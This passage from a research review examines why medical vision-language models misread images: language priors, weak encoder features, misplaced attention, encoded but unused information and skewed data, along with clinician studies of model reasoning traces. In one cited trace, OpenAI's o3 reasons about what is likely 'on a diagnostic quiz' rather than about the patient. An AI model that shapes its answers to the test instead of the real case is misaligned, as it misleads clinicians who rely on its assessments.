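Removing or swapping the image can show that an answer depended too little on it, but not where in the model the image information was lost. Researchers who have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can look for where this happened directly. They can also retrain one part of the model and check whether it makes fewer errors.

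These errors have five main possible causes. The model may rely more on the wording of the question than on the image. The image encoder's vectors may not separate diseased from healthy tissue. The language model may draw on the wrong part of the image, or it may hold the right information and fail to use it. The training data may have contained too many examples of common diseases or too few normal images. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same error.

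### The language prior as a probability

Write *v* for the image, *q* for the question and *a* for an answer. The language prior is P(*a* | *q*), the probability of the answer given the question alone. P(*a* | *v*, *q*) is its probability given the image as well. The image's effect on that answer is

log [ P(*a* | *v*, *q*) ÷ P(*a* | *q*) ]

which is zero if the image made no difference.

Suppose someone asks whether the X-ray of a breathless patient with swollen ankles shows a pleural effusion, and the words alone make "yes" 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. The X-ray is in fact clear. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the image are

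odds of "yes" = 4 × P(*v* | effusion, *q*) ÷ P(*v* | no effusion, *q*)

If a reader judges that such a clear X-ray is 40 times more likely without an effusion than with one, the odds of an effusion fall from 4 to 4 ÷ 40, a probability of 9%. If a model's vectors favour "no" by only 1.5 to 1, the odds fall to 4 ÷ 1.5, a probability of 73%, and the model reports an effusion. The image changes the natural logarithm of the probability by −2.2 for the reader and −0.1 for the model.

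If the same model had started with even odds, it would have reached 40% and correctly answered "no". Either a weaker prior or better visual evidence would therefore have prevented the error, so researchers cannot tell from the error alone which was at fault. Models do not explicitly carry out this calculation, and researchers can only approximate the prior. They usually measure it by leaving out the image or supplying a blank one, but this input is unusual and some models refuse to answer.

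Most evidence for a strong prior comes from the tests without images. Visual contrastive decoding offers another test, because it tries to cancel the prior while the model writes. It computes the probabilities for each next word with the real image and with a distorted copy, then favours words that the real image makes more likely. *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (Chang, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested it with two medical models that wrote reports on two sets of chest X-rays, and scored how well the findings in each report agreed with those in the radiologist's report. In all four combinations of model and dataset, contrastive decoding scored about 0.5 to 1.7 points lower than choosing the most probable word each time.

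This result does not rule out a strong prior. If the encoder barely distinguishes a healthy lung from a diseased one, the real and distorted images will produce similar predictions, which leaves little difference to amplify.

### Weak visual features

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, searched for the stage at which 14 open medical models lose the information they need to classify an image. They used three tasks: classifying breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant; recognising COVID-19 on CT; and recognising pneumonia on X-rays of children aged one to five. Even after further training on each task, the models averaged 86.2%, 81.4% and 75.8% respectively, and generally did worse than conventional image classifiers.

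The main tool was the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors from one layer of a model without changing the model. A layer is one of the successive processing steps in a neural network. If a probe can separate malignant from benign cases, the vectors at that layer contain information that distinguishes them. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on every layer of the encoder, the merger and the language model.

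Accuracy on ultrasound and CT usually rose through the early layers of the encoder and then levelled off, while on the X-rays it sometimes fell steadily with depth. The merger barely changed accuracy, although the paper lists loss of detail there as one of its four failure modes. In the language model, accuracy dropped at the first layer and then recovered for some models, while for others it stayed flat or declined.

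The paper condenses each curve into a "feature health score":

score = *P*(end) × (1 + growth) × stability

Here *P*(end) is the probe's accuracy at the last layer. Growth is the natural logarithm of *P*(end) divided by the geometric mean of the accuracies at the first and worst layers, and stability falls as accuracy fluctuates between layers. Because the score rewards improvement across layers, a higher score does not necessarily mean higher final accuracy. An encoder whose probe accuracy climbs steadily from 60% to 85% scores about 108, while one that stays at 85% scores 85, although their final vectors are equally useful. MedGemma-4B had the highest encoder score on ultrasound, 117, but its final accuracy of 84.0% was below average. The scores therefore only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the encoder and the language model are the main bottlenecks.

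Zhu and colleagues got better evidence about the encoder by taking the encoders out of two models and retraining them to choose the right category directly, without a language model.

| Model and method | Breast ultrasound | COVID-19 CT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL, whole model trained | 86.0% | 81.3% | 73.7% |
| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL, probe on unchanged encoder | 84.7% | 79.8% | 74.5% |
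| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL, encoder trained directly | 89.3% | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, whole model trained | 89.3% | 83.7% | 70.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, probe on unchanged encoder | 86.0% | 81.3% | 69.9% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, encoder trained directly | 93.3% | 89.1% | 85.2% |

Direct training beat whole-model training in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. Its advantage on the X-rays, about 15 points for each model, is the most convincing result. It shows that the image still contained the necessary information when it reached the encoder, so lost resolution cannot explain the poor X-ray scores. The encoder had not learned to represent the relevant differences in a form that a probe or the language model could use, and training the whole model to produce the right words did little to correct this. The training objective may not be the only reason, since whole-model training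 adjusted only a small set of added weights.

Chang and colleagues saw a similar weakness in LLaVA-Med-1.5. They plotted the model's vectors for 100 abdominal CT images in two dimensions and found that patches showing liver cancer were mixed with patches of healthy liver and neighbouring organs. The patches were more clearly separated in the same kind of plot for UniMed-CLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and their descriptions. These plots illustrate the problem but don't measure it, because a two-dimensional plot can hide distinctions that exist in the full vectors.

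### Attention on the wrong region

A language model processes tokens through many layers. In each layer, several "attention heads" independently assign weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, including the image tokens. Plotting these weights over the image gives an attention map.

In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues compared such maps with expert-marked regions. They built a test set, VGMED, from more than 40 public datasets in which organs or lesions were already outlined, and converted the outlines to boxes. GPT-4 wrote about 28,000 questions for 13,962 images, and three doctors reviewed them. Each question names what to look for or asks about its size, shape or appearance. The aim was to separate failure to locate a structure from failure to identify which structure matters.

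The researchers took the attention from the last token of the question to each image patch, averaged over the heads in a layer. They adjusted each map for the attention the model gives when asked only for a general description. One of their measures was

attention ratio = attention inside the box ÷ (average attention per patch × number of patches in the box)

Suppose the box around a lung nodule covers 4 of 100 patches and receives 12% of the attention. The ratio is 0.12 ÷ 0.04 = 3, whereas attention spread evenly across the image would give 1. A model could get a high ratio by concentrating on one corner of the box, so Liu and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. They compared the attention map with an ideal map that spreads attention evenly over the box, so a lower divergence is better.

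In all eight medical models in the study, attention matched the marked regions less well on medical images than on everyday photographs from a public collection, and the difference persisted across most layers. Similarly, the attention of LLaVA-v1.5, a general-purpose model, fell on the right objects in photographs but often missed the marked regions in medical images. The models can therefore direct attention to a named object, but they do so less reliably when the object is an organ or a lesion.

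Differences in box size could distort the comparison but probably don't explain the whole gap. Larger boxes limit how high the attention ratio can go, but they also tend to lower the KL divergence, and the medical images did worse on both measures. One of the eight models, a version of HuatuoGPT-Vision with an encoder trained on biomedical images, had the same problem, so replacing a general encoder with a medical one was not enough to fix the attention.

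Attention maps show where a layer could have taken information from, but a high weight on a patch does not prove that the patch affected the answer. Information about a lesion may also have spread to neighbouring patches inside the encoder. Covering the lesion tests its influence directly, but Liu and colleagues considered such methods too resource-intensive for their large dataset.

They did, however, test whether changing the attention improves the answers. Their correction, VGRefine, needs no retraining. It averages the maps from the 20 attention heads that best matched the marked objects in everyday photographs. It then stops the question's tokens from attending to the half of the image with the least attention on that averaged map. It does this in one middle layer, the sixteenth.

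The researchers applied VGRefine only to HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 65.3% to 68.4%. Accuracy rose most on PathVQA, from 60.7% to 67.6% (6.9 percentage points), and on VQA-RAD it rose from 67.4% to 71.2% (3.8 points). The paper reports these two gains as 11.3% and 5.6%, which are relative increases. On OmniMedVQA, a larger benchmark, accuracy rose by 4.7 points on CT questions and 6.0 points on X-ray questions but barely changed on skin and ultrasound questions.

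Liu and colleagues argue that such consistent gains would occur only if poor grounding were holding the model back. The gains fit that explanation, but discarding anywhere from 30% to 90% of the image changed accuracy by less than one point on each of the four benchmarks. If the benefit came from directing the model to the right region, one might expect the size of that region to matter more. Discarding randomly chosen patches would show whether the location matters at all.

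Five clinicians also compared attention maps from before and after the correction in 20 cases, and preferred the corrected map 76% of the time. VGRefine removes scattered attention by design, so this preference shows that the corrected maps looked more sensible to clinicians, not that the answers deserved more trust.

### Correct information that goes unused

A model might encode the right answer internally and still write the wrong one. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios tested this on open general-purpose and medical models in *MedProb* (September 2026). They gave each model an image, a question and a list of options, and recorded the vector for the last input token at every layer. They then trained a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, to choose the right option. They trained the probe on up to 1,000 questions with known answers and used a separate set to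 choose the best layer.

The probes were much more accurate than the models' written answers. Gemma-4B answered 57.0% of PathVQA questions correctly, while a probe on its vectors reached 86.4%. For Qwen3-VL-30B, average accuracy across PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD was 73.4% for written answers and 84.6% with probes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is often getting the information out of the model.

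In one example, the model was asked a yes/no question about a pathology image. It described a lobulated mass with a bluish, cartilage-like colour, concluded that this was typical of a cartilage tumour, and answered "yes". The probe chose the correct answer, "no". The researchers judged that the model had described real features but drawn a false conclusion from them.

However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on examples of the test, while the models answered without any. It could have learned patterns in the questions, such as which kinds usually have the answer "yes". The researchers checked this for two general-purpose models by training new probes with every image replaced by a black one, or with images shuffled among the questions.

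| Model and benchmark | Written answer, real image | Probe, real image | Probe, black image | Probe, shuffled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

The probe was 7 to 16 points more accurate with the real image than with a black one, so the vectors contain relevant visual information. But on VQA-RAD, a probe with no useful image was about as accurate as the model's written answers with the real image, so part of the probe's lead could come from what it learned about the questions. To establish that the models left visual information unused, researchers would also need to know how much the accuracy of the written answers falls with a black image. If it falls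 as much as the probe's accuracy does, the models are already using as much of the image as the probe is.

The paper's main results include no such control for PathVQA, where the probes' lead was largest. There are two reasons to doubt that this lead reflects visual information the models failed to use. First, when the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on the benchmark's training questions, the models' written answers matched the probes on PathVQA. Second, the larger pathology model in *PathoJev* scored 86.2% on PathVQA without images, about the same as the best probes scored with them, although the two studies used different selections of questions.

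On the other two benchmarks, the probes still outperformed the fine-tuned models, averaging 84.7% against 79.5% on SLAKE and 70.3% against 59.5% on VQA-RAD. These models had seen at least as many labelled examples as the probes, so this comparison is better evidence of unused information than the headline gap, although it covers only two models.

The effect of option order is further evidence that small models can lose information when they write the answer. Moving the correct option from last place to first raised InternVL3-1B's written accuracy by 10.5 points but changed its probe's accuracy by only 2.1. The same move changed Qwen2.5-VL-32B's written accuracy by 0.4 points, so this weakness may matter little in larger models.

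Zhu and colleagues' results point more towards the encoder. After training on the task, ShizhenGPT-7B-VL and MedGemma-1.5-4B scored within about 3.5 points above or below a probe on the unchanged encoder, which suggests that they used most of the information in the encoder's output. The two studies are compatible if models leave some of this information unused on unfamiliar tasks but are limited by their visual features once trained on a task.

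Zhu and colleagues suggest a reason the language model adds so little. In the models they describe, the image comes before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the language model processes the image tokens without any information from the question. The question's tokens can still draw on the image, but they cannot change how the image tokens are processed. Placing the question before the image would be a simple test of this explanation.

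### Skewed training data

If most of the X-rays in a model's training data show disease, the model may learn that disease is the likely answer. Kim and colleagues compare this with availability bias in doctors, who may favour diagnoses they have seen recently or remember easily. They draw on earlier literature and do not measure how often each diagnosis appeared in a model's training data.

The pneumonia task in *Lost in the Hype* allows a rough check. Of the dataset's 5,856 X-rays, 4,273 (73%) show pneumonia. The paper does not report how many pneumonias were missed or how many were false alarms, but readers can calculate both from the accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonias a model found with the share of its pneumonia diagnoses that were correct. The accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 624, the size of the dataset's standard test set,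 which contains 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 without.

MedGemma-4B's accuracy of 70.51% and F1 score of 80.91% are possible only if it recognised all 390 pneumonias but also diagnosed pneumonia in 184 of the 234 normal X-rays. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B recognised 389 of the pneumonias and diagnosed pneumonia in 133 of the normal X-rays. Almost all the errors were therefore pneumonia diagnoses in healthy children, as one would expect if the models had learned to favour that diagnosis.

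But skewed data alone cannot explain this, because the two encoders trained directly on the same task reached 85% and 88%. Weak visual features may have made the models rely more on how common each answer was in training, as in the effusion example. Training on equal numbers of normal and abnormal X-rays would help separate the two causes.

The evidence on the leading general-purpose models is indirect and mixed. Gemini 3 Pro's mirages tended towards disease, and GPT-6 Astra overused the diagnosis of the most common skin cancer. On the teaching cases in RadM-Bench, however, models did better on rare diseases than on common ones. Teaching collections and journal articles over-represent unusual cases, so the diseases that are common in a model's training data may not be the ones that are common in a clinic. Outsiders don't know what data the developers used, so they cannot check whether the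 diagnoses a model gives most often are also the most frequent in its training data.

### Retraining as a test of the causes

If one of these causes is important, a change that targets it should reduce errors. MedAlign, a method from Chang and colleagues, targets weak features and misplaced attention together. It uses the medical encoder UniMed-CLIP as a teacher while the model learns to write reports. One part of the training rewards the model for giving similar vectors to image patches that have similar vectors in the teacher. The other rewards attention maps that resemble the teacher's. The model keeps its own encoder, because replacing it would require retraining much of the model.

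MedAlign produced small gains in agreement with the radiologists' findings. Compared with the same decoding method alone, it added 0.4 and 2.0 points on the two sets of X-rays for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, and 1.9 and 0.7 points for LLaVA-Med-1.5, both small medical models. The improvement supports the idea that features and attention contribute to errors, but scores on the harder dataset stayed below 30 out of 100, so most of the disagreement with radiologists remained.

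In a July 2026 study, Zafar and colleagues tried to reduce the language prior in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model. They trained it with "hard negatives", look-alike images paired with a different reference answer. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and another 0.5 if its answer changed when the look-alike replaced the original. A model that relied on the question alone would never receive the extra half point. The retrained model, CORAL, raised accuracy on 400 questions from 56.5% to 63.3%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.75 to 12.5 points.

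The paper's other measurements suggest that better use of the image was not the main reason.

| Condition | Original model | CORAL | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 56.5% | 63.3% | +6.8 |
| Plain grey image | 43.5% | 51.0% | +7.5 |
| Shuffled image | 43.8% | 46.8% | +3.0 |
| No image | 34.5% | 50.8% | +16.3 |

Accuracy rose slightly more with a grey image than with the real one. CORAL kept the same answer after shuffling on 69.8% of questions, up from 51.8%, although the training was meant to make answers more sensitive to the image. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this unfavourable result. They also acknowledge that the training and testing benchmarks overlap, which could have taught the model patterns in the questions. The larger gap between real and shuffled images is more encouraging, but it could be due to chance.

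The reward may also be part of the cause. When a look-alike did not change the correct answer, the model could still earn the bonus by switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

Other methods change how a vision-language model reaches an answer without changing its weights. In *Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026), one copy of a model proposes a diagnosis, a second looks for visual evidence against it, and a third weighs the two sides. If the first suggests pneumonia, for example, the second might look for clear lung fields. A separate medical encoder highlights the image regions that best match this contrary evidence. The aim is to stop an early guess from shaping everything the model then reports about the image.

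Unlike the other corrections, the debate method was tested on leading closed models of late 2025. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.5% on VQA-RAD and from 68.1% to 76.3% on a set of difficult chest X-ray questions. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained about 4 points on VQA-RAD, and about 8 and 6 points respectively on the X-ray questions. For GPT-5.1, the debate used nearly four times as many tokens and raised the estimated cost per thousand questions from $6.00 to $22.50.

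It is unclear how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from the extra encoder. With GPT-4o on VQA-RAD, the full system scored 78.2% and a debate in words alone scored 69.3%. The paper gives two scores for GPT-4o alone, 74.3% in the main comparison and 66.5% in the experiment that removes components. The words-only debate was therefore 5.0 points worse than the first score but 2.8 points better than the second. Either way, most of the benefit seems to have depended on the contrary visual evidence, which fits a problem with grounding better than it fits too little reasoning.

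### Whether medical training helps

The evidence is inconsistent on whether further training on medical images helps general-purpose encoders, which learn mostly from everyday pictures.

| Study | Comparison | Images used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 7 general-purpose and 4 medical models | No | Median share of answers free of hallucination: 76.6% general-purpose, 51.3% medical |
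| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | 14 medical models, each with its general-purpose original | Yes | Probe accuracy changed by −4.9 to +11.3 points; medical better in 8 pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 medical models and the general-purpose models they were built on | Yes | Average accuracy changed by −1.7 to +1.4 points |
| Liu and colleagues | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and two older general-purpose models | Yes | 65.3% medical; 48.9% and 48.5% general-purpose |

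Kim and colleagues found the 25-point gap on text-only tasks, so it does not show how well either group reads images. The two groups also differed in ways other than medical training, including the size and age of the models.

*MedProb* also makes a fairer comparison, between 14 pairs of models that share a starting point. Medical training raised probe accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across these pairs, but the average change was about zero without MediX-R1-2B, which gained 11.3 points over Qwen3-VL-2B. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trained MediX-R1, may shape the vectors better than training on example answers. Familiarity with the questions seems at least as likely an explanation, because MediX-R1's training included material from the same three benchmarks. The gain also implies an average accuracy of about 92% for a 2-billion-parameter model,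 above the 87% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned both the medical and the general-purpose model in each pair on the classification tasks before comparing them. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by only 1.4 points, and MedGemma-4B did slightly worse than Gemma-3-4B. This comparison may understate how much medical training helps ordinary users, since the general-purpose models were also trained on each task.

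In the clearest contrary result, reported by Liu and colleagues, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B scored more than 16 points higher than two general-purpose models, Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-v1.6, on four benchmarks that none of the three had trained on. But both general-purpose models were old by 2026, and neither shared HuatuoGPT-Vision's starting point. In the same table, the medical model LLaVA-Med scored 45.4%, below both. MedGemma detected pneumothorax better than Qwen2.5-VL, which also suggests that medical training can help with particular findings, but those two models had different starting points too.

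These results do not support choosing a model because it is labeled as medical. They also provide little evidence about whether medical training would improve the strongest general-purpose models, because all the matched pairs were open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### The leading closed models

None of the attention maps or probes described above come from GPT, Gemini or Claude. Their developers do not release the weights, so outside researchers cannot measure the models' internal vectors or attention. They can still use methods that work through ordinary queries, such as the debate system or the hallucination detector that Zou and colleagues built. The detector alters the part of the image that corresponds to each phrase in an answer, asks the model the same question again and checks whether the phrase still appears. Such methods can flag a suspect statement, but they cannot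 distinguish weak visual features from visual information that the model encoded but did not use.

Results from small open models may not apply to models like Gemini 3 Pro. Images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy far more than that of most of the small models, so its visual features are probably much stronger or better used. The same five causes could still affect such a model, but their relative importance may be quite different.

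## What clinicians find in the models' written reasoning

When a model explains its diagnosis, clinicians can check each finding it describes against the image and judge whether the diagnosis follows. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, this way in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They gave the model 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to one of the options. Nine physicians first answered the questions in their own specialties, then judged each part of the model's explanation against the journal's official one.

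GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 60 of the model's 169 correct answers (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the recalled knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it gave no sound reason for ruling out a similar eye disorder.

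The 35.5% figure is rough because only one physician judged each question. When a second physician rated the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement was lowest on image descriptions, where the physicians had found the most flaws. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.47 for image descriptions and 0.70 for reasoning. The true share may be higher, because physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, and one of the nine found none. Nobody judged the physicians' own explanations, so the study cannot show how often a correct human answer has a flawed explanation.

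More recently, Miki and colleagues tested models on 94 questions from the 2025 Japanese board exam. Two radiologists scored each response's description of the findings from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The table counts a description as poor if its average score was 2.5 or lower. The last column is a minimum, calculated by assuming that every wrong answer also had a poor description.

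| Model | Correct answers | Poor descriptions | Correct answers with a poor description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | At least 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | At least 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | At least 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 35 | At least 11 |

At least a fifth of GPT-5.1's correct answers therefore came with a poor description of the image. The problem that Jin and colleagues found persisted in late 2025, although it may have become uncommon in Gemini 3 Pro. The radiologists assigned one main error to each of the 109 poor descriptions: hallucination in 47, a poor description of a real abnormality in 37, a missed lesion in 22, and no attempt to interpret the image in three, all from GPT-5.1.

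### The RadLE error classification

RadLE prompted the models for only a diagnosis, but the chat websites also displayed reasoning traces, the text that models write as they work towards an answer. Radiologists and cognitive psychologists reviewed these traces, and Datta and colleagues used the reviews to classify the errors. All their examples come from GPT-5, the most accurate model in the test.

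| Error | What the image showed | What GPT-5 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | A ureterocele, where the lower end of the ureter balloons into the bladder | No mention of the ballooning |
| Over-detection | Normal kidneys, in the same patient | Multiple cysts in both kidneys, therefore polycystic kidney disease |
| Mislocalisation | A hydatid cyst, caused by a tapeworm, in the right atrium of the heart | A cyst in the mediastinum, the central part of the chest |
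| Misinterpretation | A dislocated joint between the collarbone and shoulder blade | A raised collarbone, but a diagnosis of posterior shoulder dislocation |
| Premature closure | Joubert syndrome, an inherited brain malformation | Central pontine myelinolysis, based only on an abnormality in the pons, part of the brainstem |
| Findings that contradict the conclusion | An abnormal chest X-ray | Over-inflated lungs and a low diaphragm, but a normal X-ray overall |

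Under-detection is another name for omission, and over-detection is close to hallucination. Both occurred in the ureterocele case, where GPT-5 missed the real abnormality and reported another that did not exist, which led to a serious diagnosis in a patient with normal kidneys.

Two of the examples are weaker. The heart lies within the mediastinum, so GPT-5's location for the hydatid cyst was imprecise rather than wrong. In the Joubert case, Datta and colleagues cite GPT-5's phrase "no further explanations needed" as a sign that it stopped considering alternatives too soon. But the prompt told the model not to explain its answer, so the phrase may reflect that instruction.

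The classification also includes four patterns named after human cognitive biases:

- **Anchoring or confirmation bias** means keeping an early diagnosis despite contrary evidence. In a patient with an underdeveloped thigh bone, GPT-5 first assumed that both hips were displaced. It briefly described features of the correct diagnosis, then returned to hip dysplasia.
- **Availability bias** means favouring diagnoses that come readily to mind. GPT-5 tended to diagnose pneumonia or pulmonary embolism in patients with rare malformations of the lung's blood vessels. Datta and colleagues suggest that the public datasets used in training contain many such acute cases.
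- **Inattentional bias** means neglecting a relevant part of the image. In a patient with cirrhosis, GPT-5 concentrated on a dark area in the spleen that was only an imaging artefact. It overlooked the shrunken liver and the swollen veins in the oesophagus.
- **Framing** means that the wording of the request affects the answer. GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between bones in a foot but named only one in its diagnosis, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

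Datta and colleagues also published traces from all five models on two cases. One was a CT image of a Spigelian hernia, in which tissue pushes through a weak spot in the side of the abdominal wall. The models gave five different diagnoses, none of them the hernia. GPT-5's trace mentioned "previous diagnoses like Crohn's" and an earlier bowel problem, although the prompt contained no medical history. The classification has no category for an invented history, because it was designed for single images read without a patient history. The trace from OpenAI's o3 described a kidney lesion as more likely to be cancer "on a diagnostic quiz", so its reasoning was partly about the test rather than the patient.

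The second case was an MRI of a Dandy–Walker malformation, in which part of the cerebellum is underdeveloped and a large cyst fills the space behind it. Four models diagnosed it correctly. GPT-5 first described a nodule in the cyst wall, later wrote that there was no nodule, and finally diagnosed a different kind of cyst.

These cases show that such errors occur, but not how often. Datta and colleagues write that perceptual errors, particularly under-detection, were prevalent, but they do not give counts or say how often reviewers agreed on a classification.

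### Error rates and potential harm in neuroradiology

In *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*, Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025) counted the errors in five models' responses to 100 brain and spine cases from the teaching website Radiopaedia. They tested the models in January and February 2025. Each case had one to four images and a clinical summary that averaged nine words. The prompt asked for the type of scan, a description of the images, the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. Two neuroradiologists then classified the errors, with a kappa of 0.72, and could record several in one response.

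| | Gemini 2.0 | o1 | Llama 3.2 90B | Qwen 2.5 | Grok-2-vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis | 35% | 27% | 24% | 23% | 9% |
| Correct diagnosis among three | 52% | 47% | 43% | 40% | 21% |
| Inaccurate description | 35% | 43% | 54% | 58% | 72% |
| Wrong region or side | 26% | 29% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Missed abnormality | 27% | 25% | 31% | 33% | 41% |
| Invented finding | 17% | 19% | 26% | 23% | 42% |
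| Wrong scan type or sequence | 6% | 11% | 21% | 18% | 27% |
| Potentially harmful diagnosis | 28% | 37% | 30% | 32% | 45% |

Five neuroradiologists with 8 to 17 years' experience averaged 86.2% on the same cases. The paper's text gives the 42% rate of invented findings as Qwen's, but its table lists 42% for Grok-2-vision and 23% for Qwen. The table is more likely to be right, because Grok-2-vision was the least accurate model and had the highest rate in every other error category.

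Some errors had an identifiable source. Most of the models labelled susceptibility-weighted MRI images, which reveal traces of old bleeding, as T1 or T2, the two most common sequences. They then misread diseases that show up mainly on susceptibility-weighted images. On a set of coronal images, which show the brain as if from the front, o1 diagnosed scarring of the hippocampus although the hippocampus looked normal. Radiologists often use that view to look for such scarring, so the model may have associated the view with the disease.

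A diagnosis counted as harmful if it could delay urgent treatment, confuse a benign lesion with a malignant one, or lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure. Raters agreed less well on harm, with a kappa of 0.64. For every model, 39% to 51% of wrong diagnoses were potentially harmful, so Gemini 2.0's overall rate was lower mainly because it made fewer wrong diagnoses.

The comparison with people is less reliable. Meddeb and colleagues report a harm rate of 15% for the neuroradiologists, who were wrong only 13.8% of the time on average. A correct diagnosis should not count as harmful, so the two figures appear to have been counted differently. The raters also knew whether each answer came from a person or a model. Meddeb and colleagues also write that the neuroradiologist who chose the cases took no part in scoring, but later list the same person as one of the two raters.

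### Errors in seeing and errors in reasoning

The studies by Jin, Datta and Meddeb and their colleagues suggest that models mostly fail at reading the image. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its benchmark has 120 difficult neurology cases with scans, patient histories and test results. Two neurologists classified 100 wrong answers by main error, with a kappa of 0.82. In 51% of these answers, the model had described the important findings but drawn the wrong conclusion. It had missed or misread a finding in 27%, invented one in 13% and lacked the necessary knowledge in 9%.

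The difference probably comes largely from the cases. Jing and colleagues' cases included much more text than the nine-word summaries in the neuroradiology study, and that text may have given the models some of the findings. Some cases also required the models to distinguish normal ageing, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease, which depends heavily on memory tests and daily functioning, so a model could describe the scan correctly and still get the diagnosis wrong. Jing and colleagues also examined only wrong answers and assigned each a single main error, while Jin and colleagues counted every flawed part of an explanation, including in correct answers.

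*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, likewise found that models recognised diagnostic features more often than they gave good clinical reasoning. Claude recognised the key features in 92% of its answers, but two specialists rated its reasoning as good in only 61%. The figures for Gemini were 86% and 40%. The researchers caution that a good rating describes the quality of the text and does not show that a model reasons like an expert.

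If the first description is wrong, more reasoning may not help. Datta and colleagues ran GPT-5 on RadLE at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Accuracy was 25%, 25% and 26%, while the average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that both general-purpose and medical models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning can compound an early error in reading the image. GPT-5's diagnosis of polycystic kidney disease fits this explanation, because it would have been reasonable if the cysts had been real.

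### Comparison with radiologists' errors

Missed abnormalities also account for most of radiologists' errors. Radiologists can settle on a diagnosis too early too, and Datta and colleagues took their term for this, "premature closure", from research on doctors. A missed lesion looks much the same in a model's report as in a radiologist's, but the cause may differ. A radiologist may never have looked at the lesion, whereas a model's encoder processes every patch of the image it receives.

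Confident, detailed descriptions of findings that do not exist seem more typical of models than of radiologists. GPT-5, for example, described cysts throughout two normal kidneys. Radiologists report false findings too, but they usually misread something that is in the image, such as overlapping blood vessels that resemble a nodule. Basic mistakes about the type of scan or part of the body also seem more typical of models, since a radiologist almost always knows which examination is on the screen.

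These basic mistakes have become much rarer. Miki and colleagues found no mistakes about the type of scan in the 109 poor descriptions. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), radiologists checked the reasoning of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models on 198 image questions. All five models identified the type of scan and the body part at least 99% of the time. The wording of the exam questions may have revealed some of these answers, but the improvement since early 2025 is still large.

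Finding the lesion remained harder. Gemini 3 Pro explicitly identified the abnormality in 175 of the 198 questions (88.4%), yet the radiologists credited it with the correct location in 189 (95.5%). They therefore credited the model with locating a lesion it had not explicitly identified in at least 14 questions. It may have named the right area but not the abnormality there, so the higher figure does not show that it found 95.5% of the lesions. Hallucination persisted, accounting for 7 of the model's 13 poor descriptions on the Japanese exam.

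None of these studies applied the same error classification to human readers. The neuroradiologists in Meddeb and colleagues' study gave only a diagnosis, while the models also had to describe the images, so the models had more chances to make a visible mistake. In a fairer test, both would describe the same images, and raters would judge the descriptions without knowing who wrote them.

### Where radiologists look

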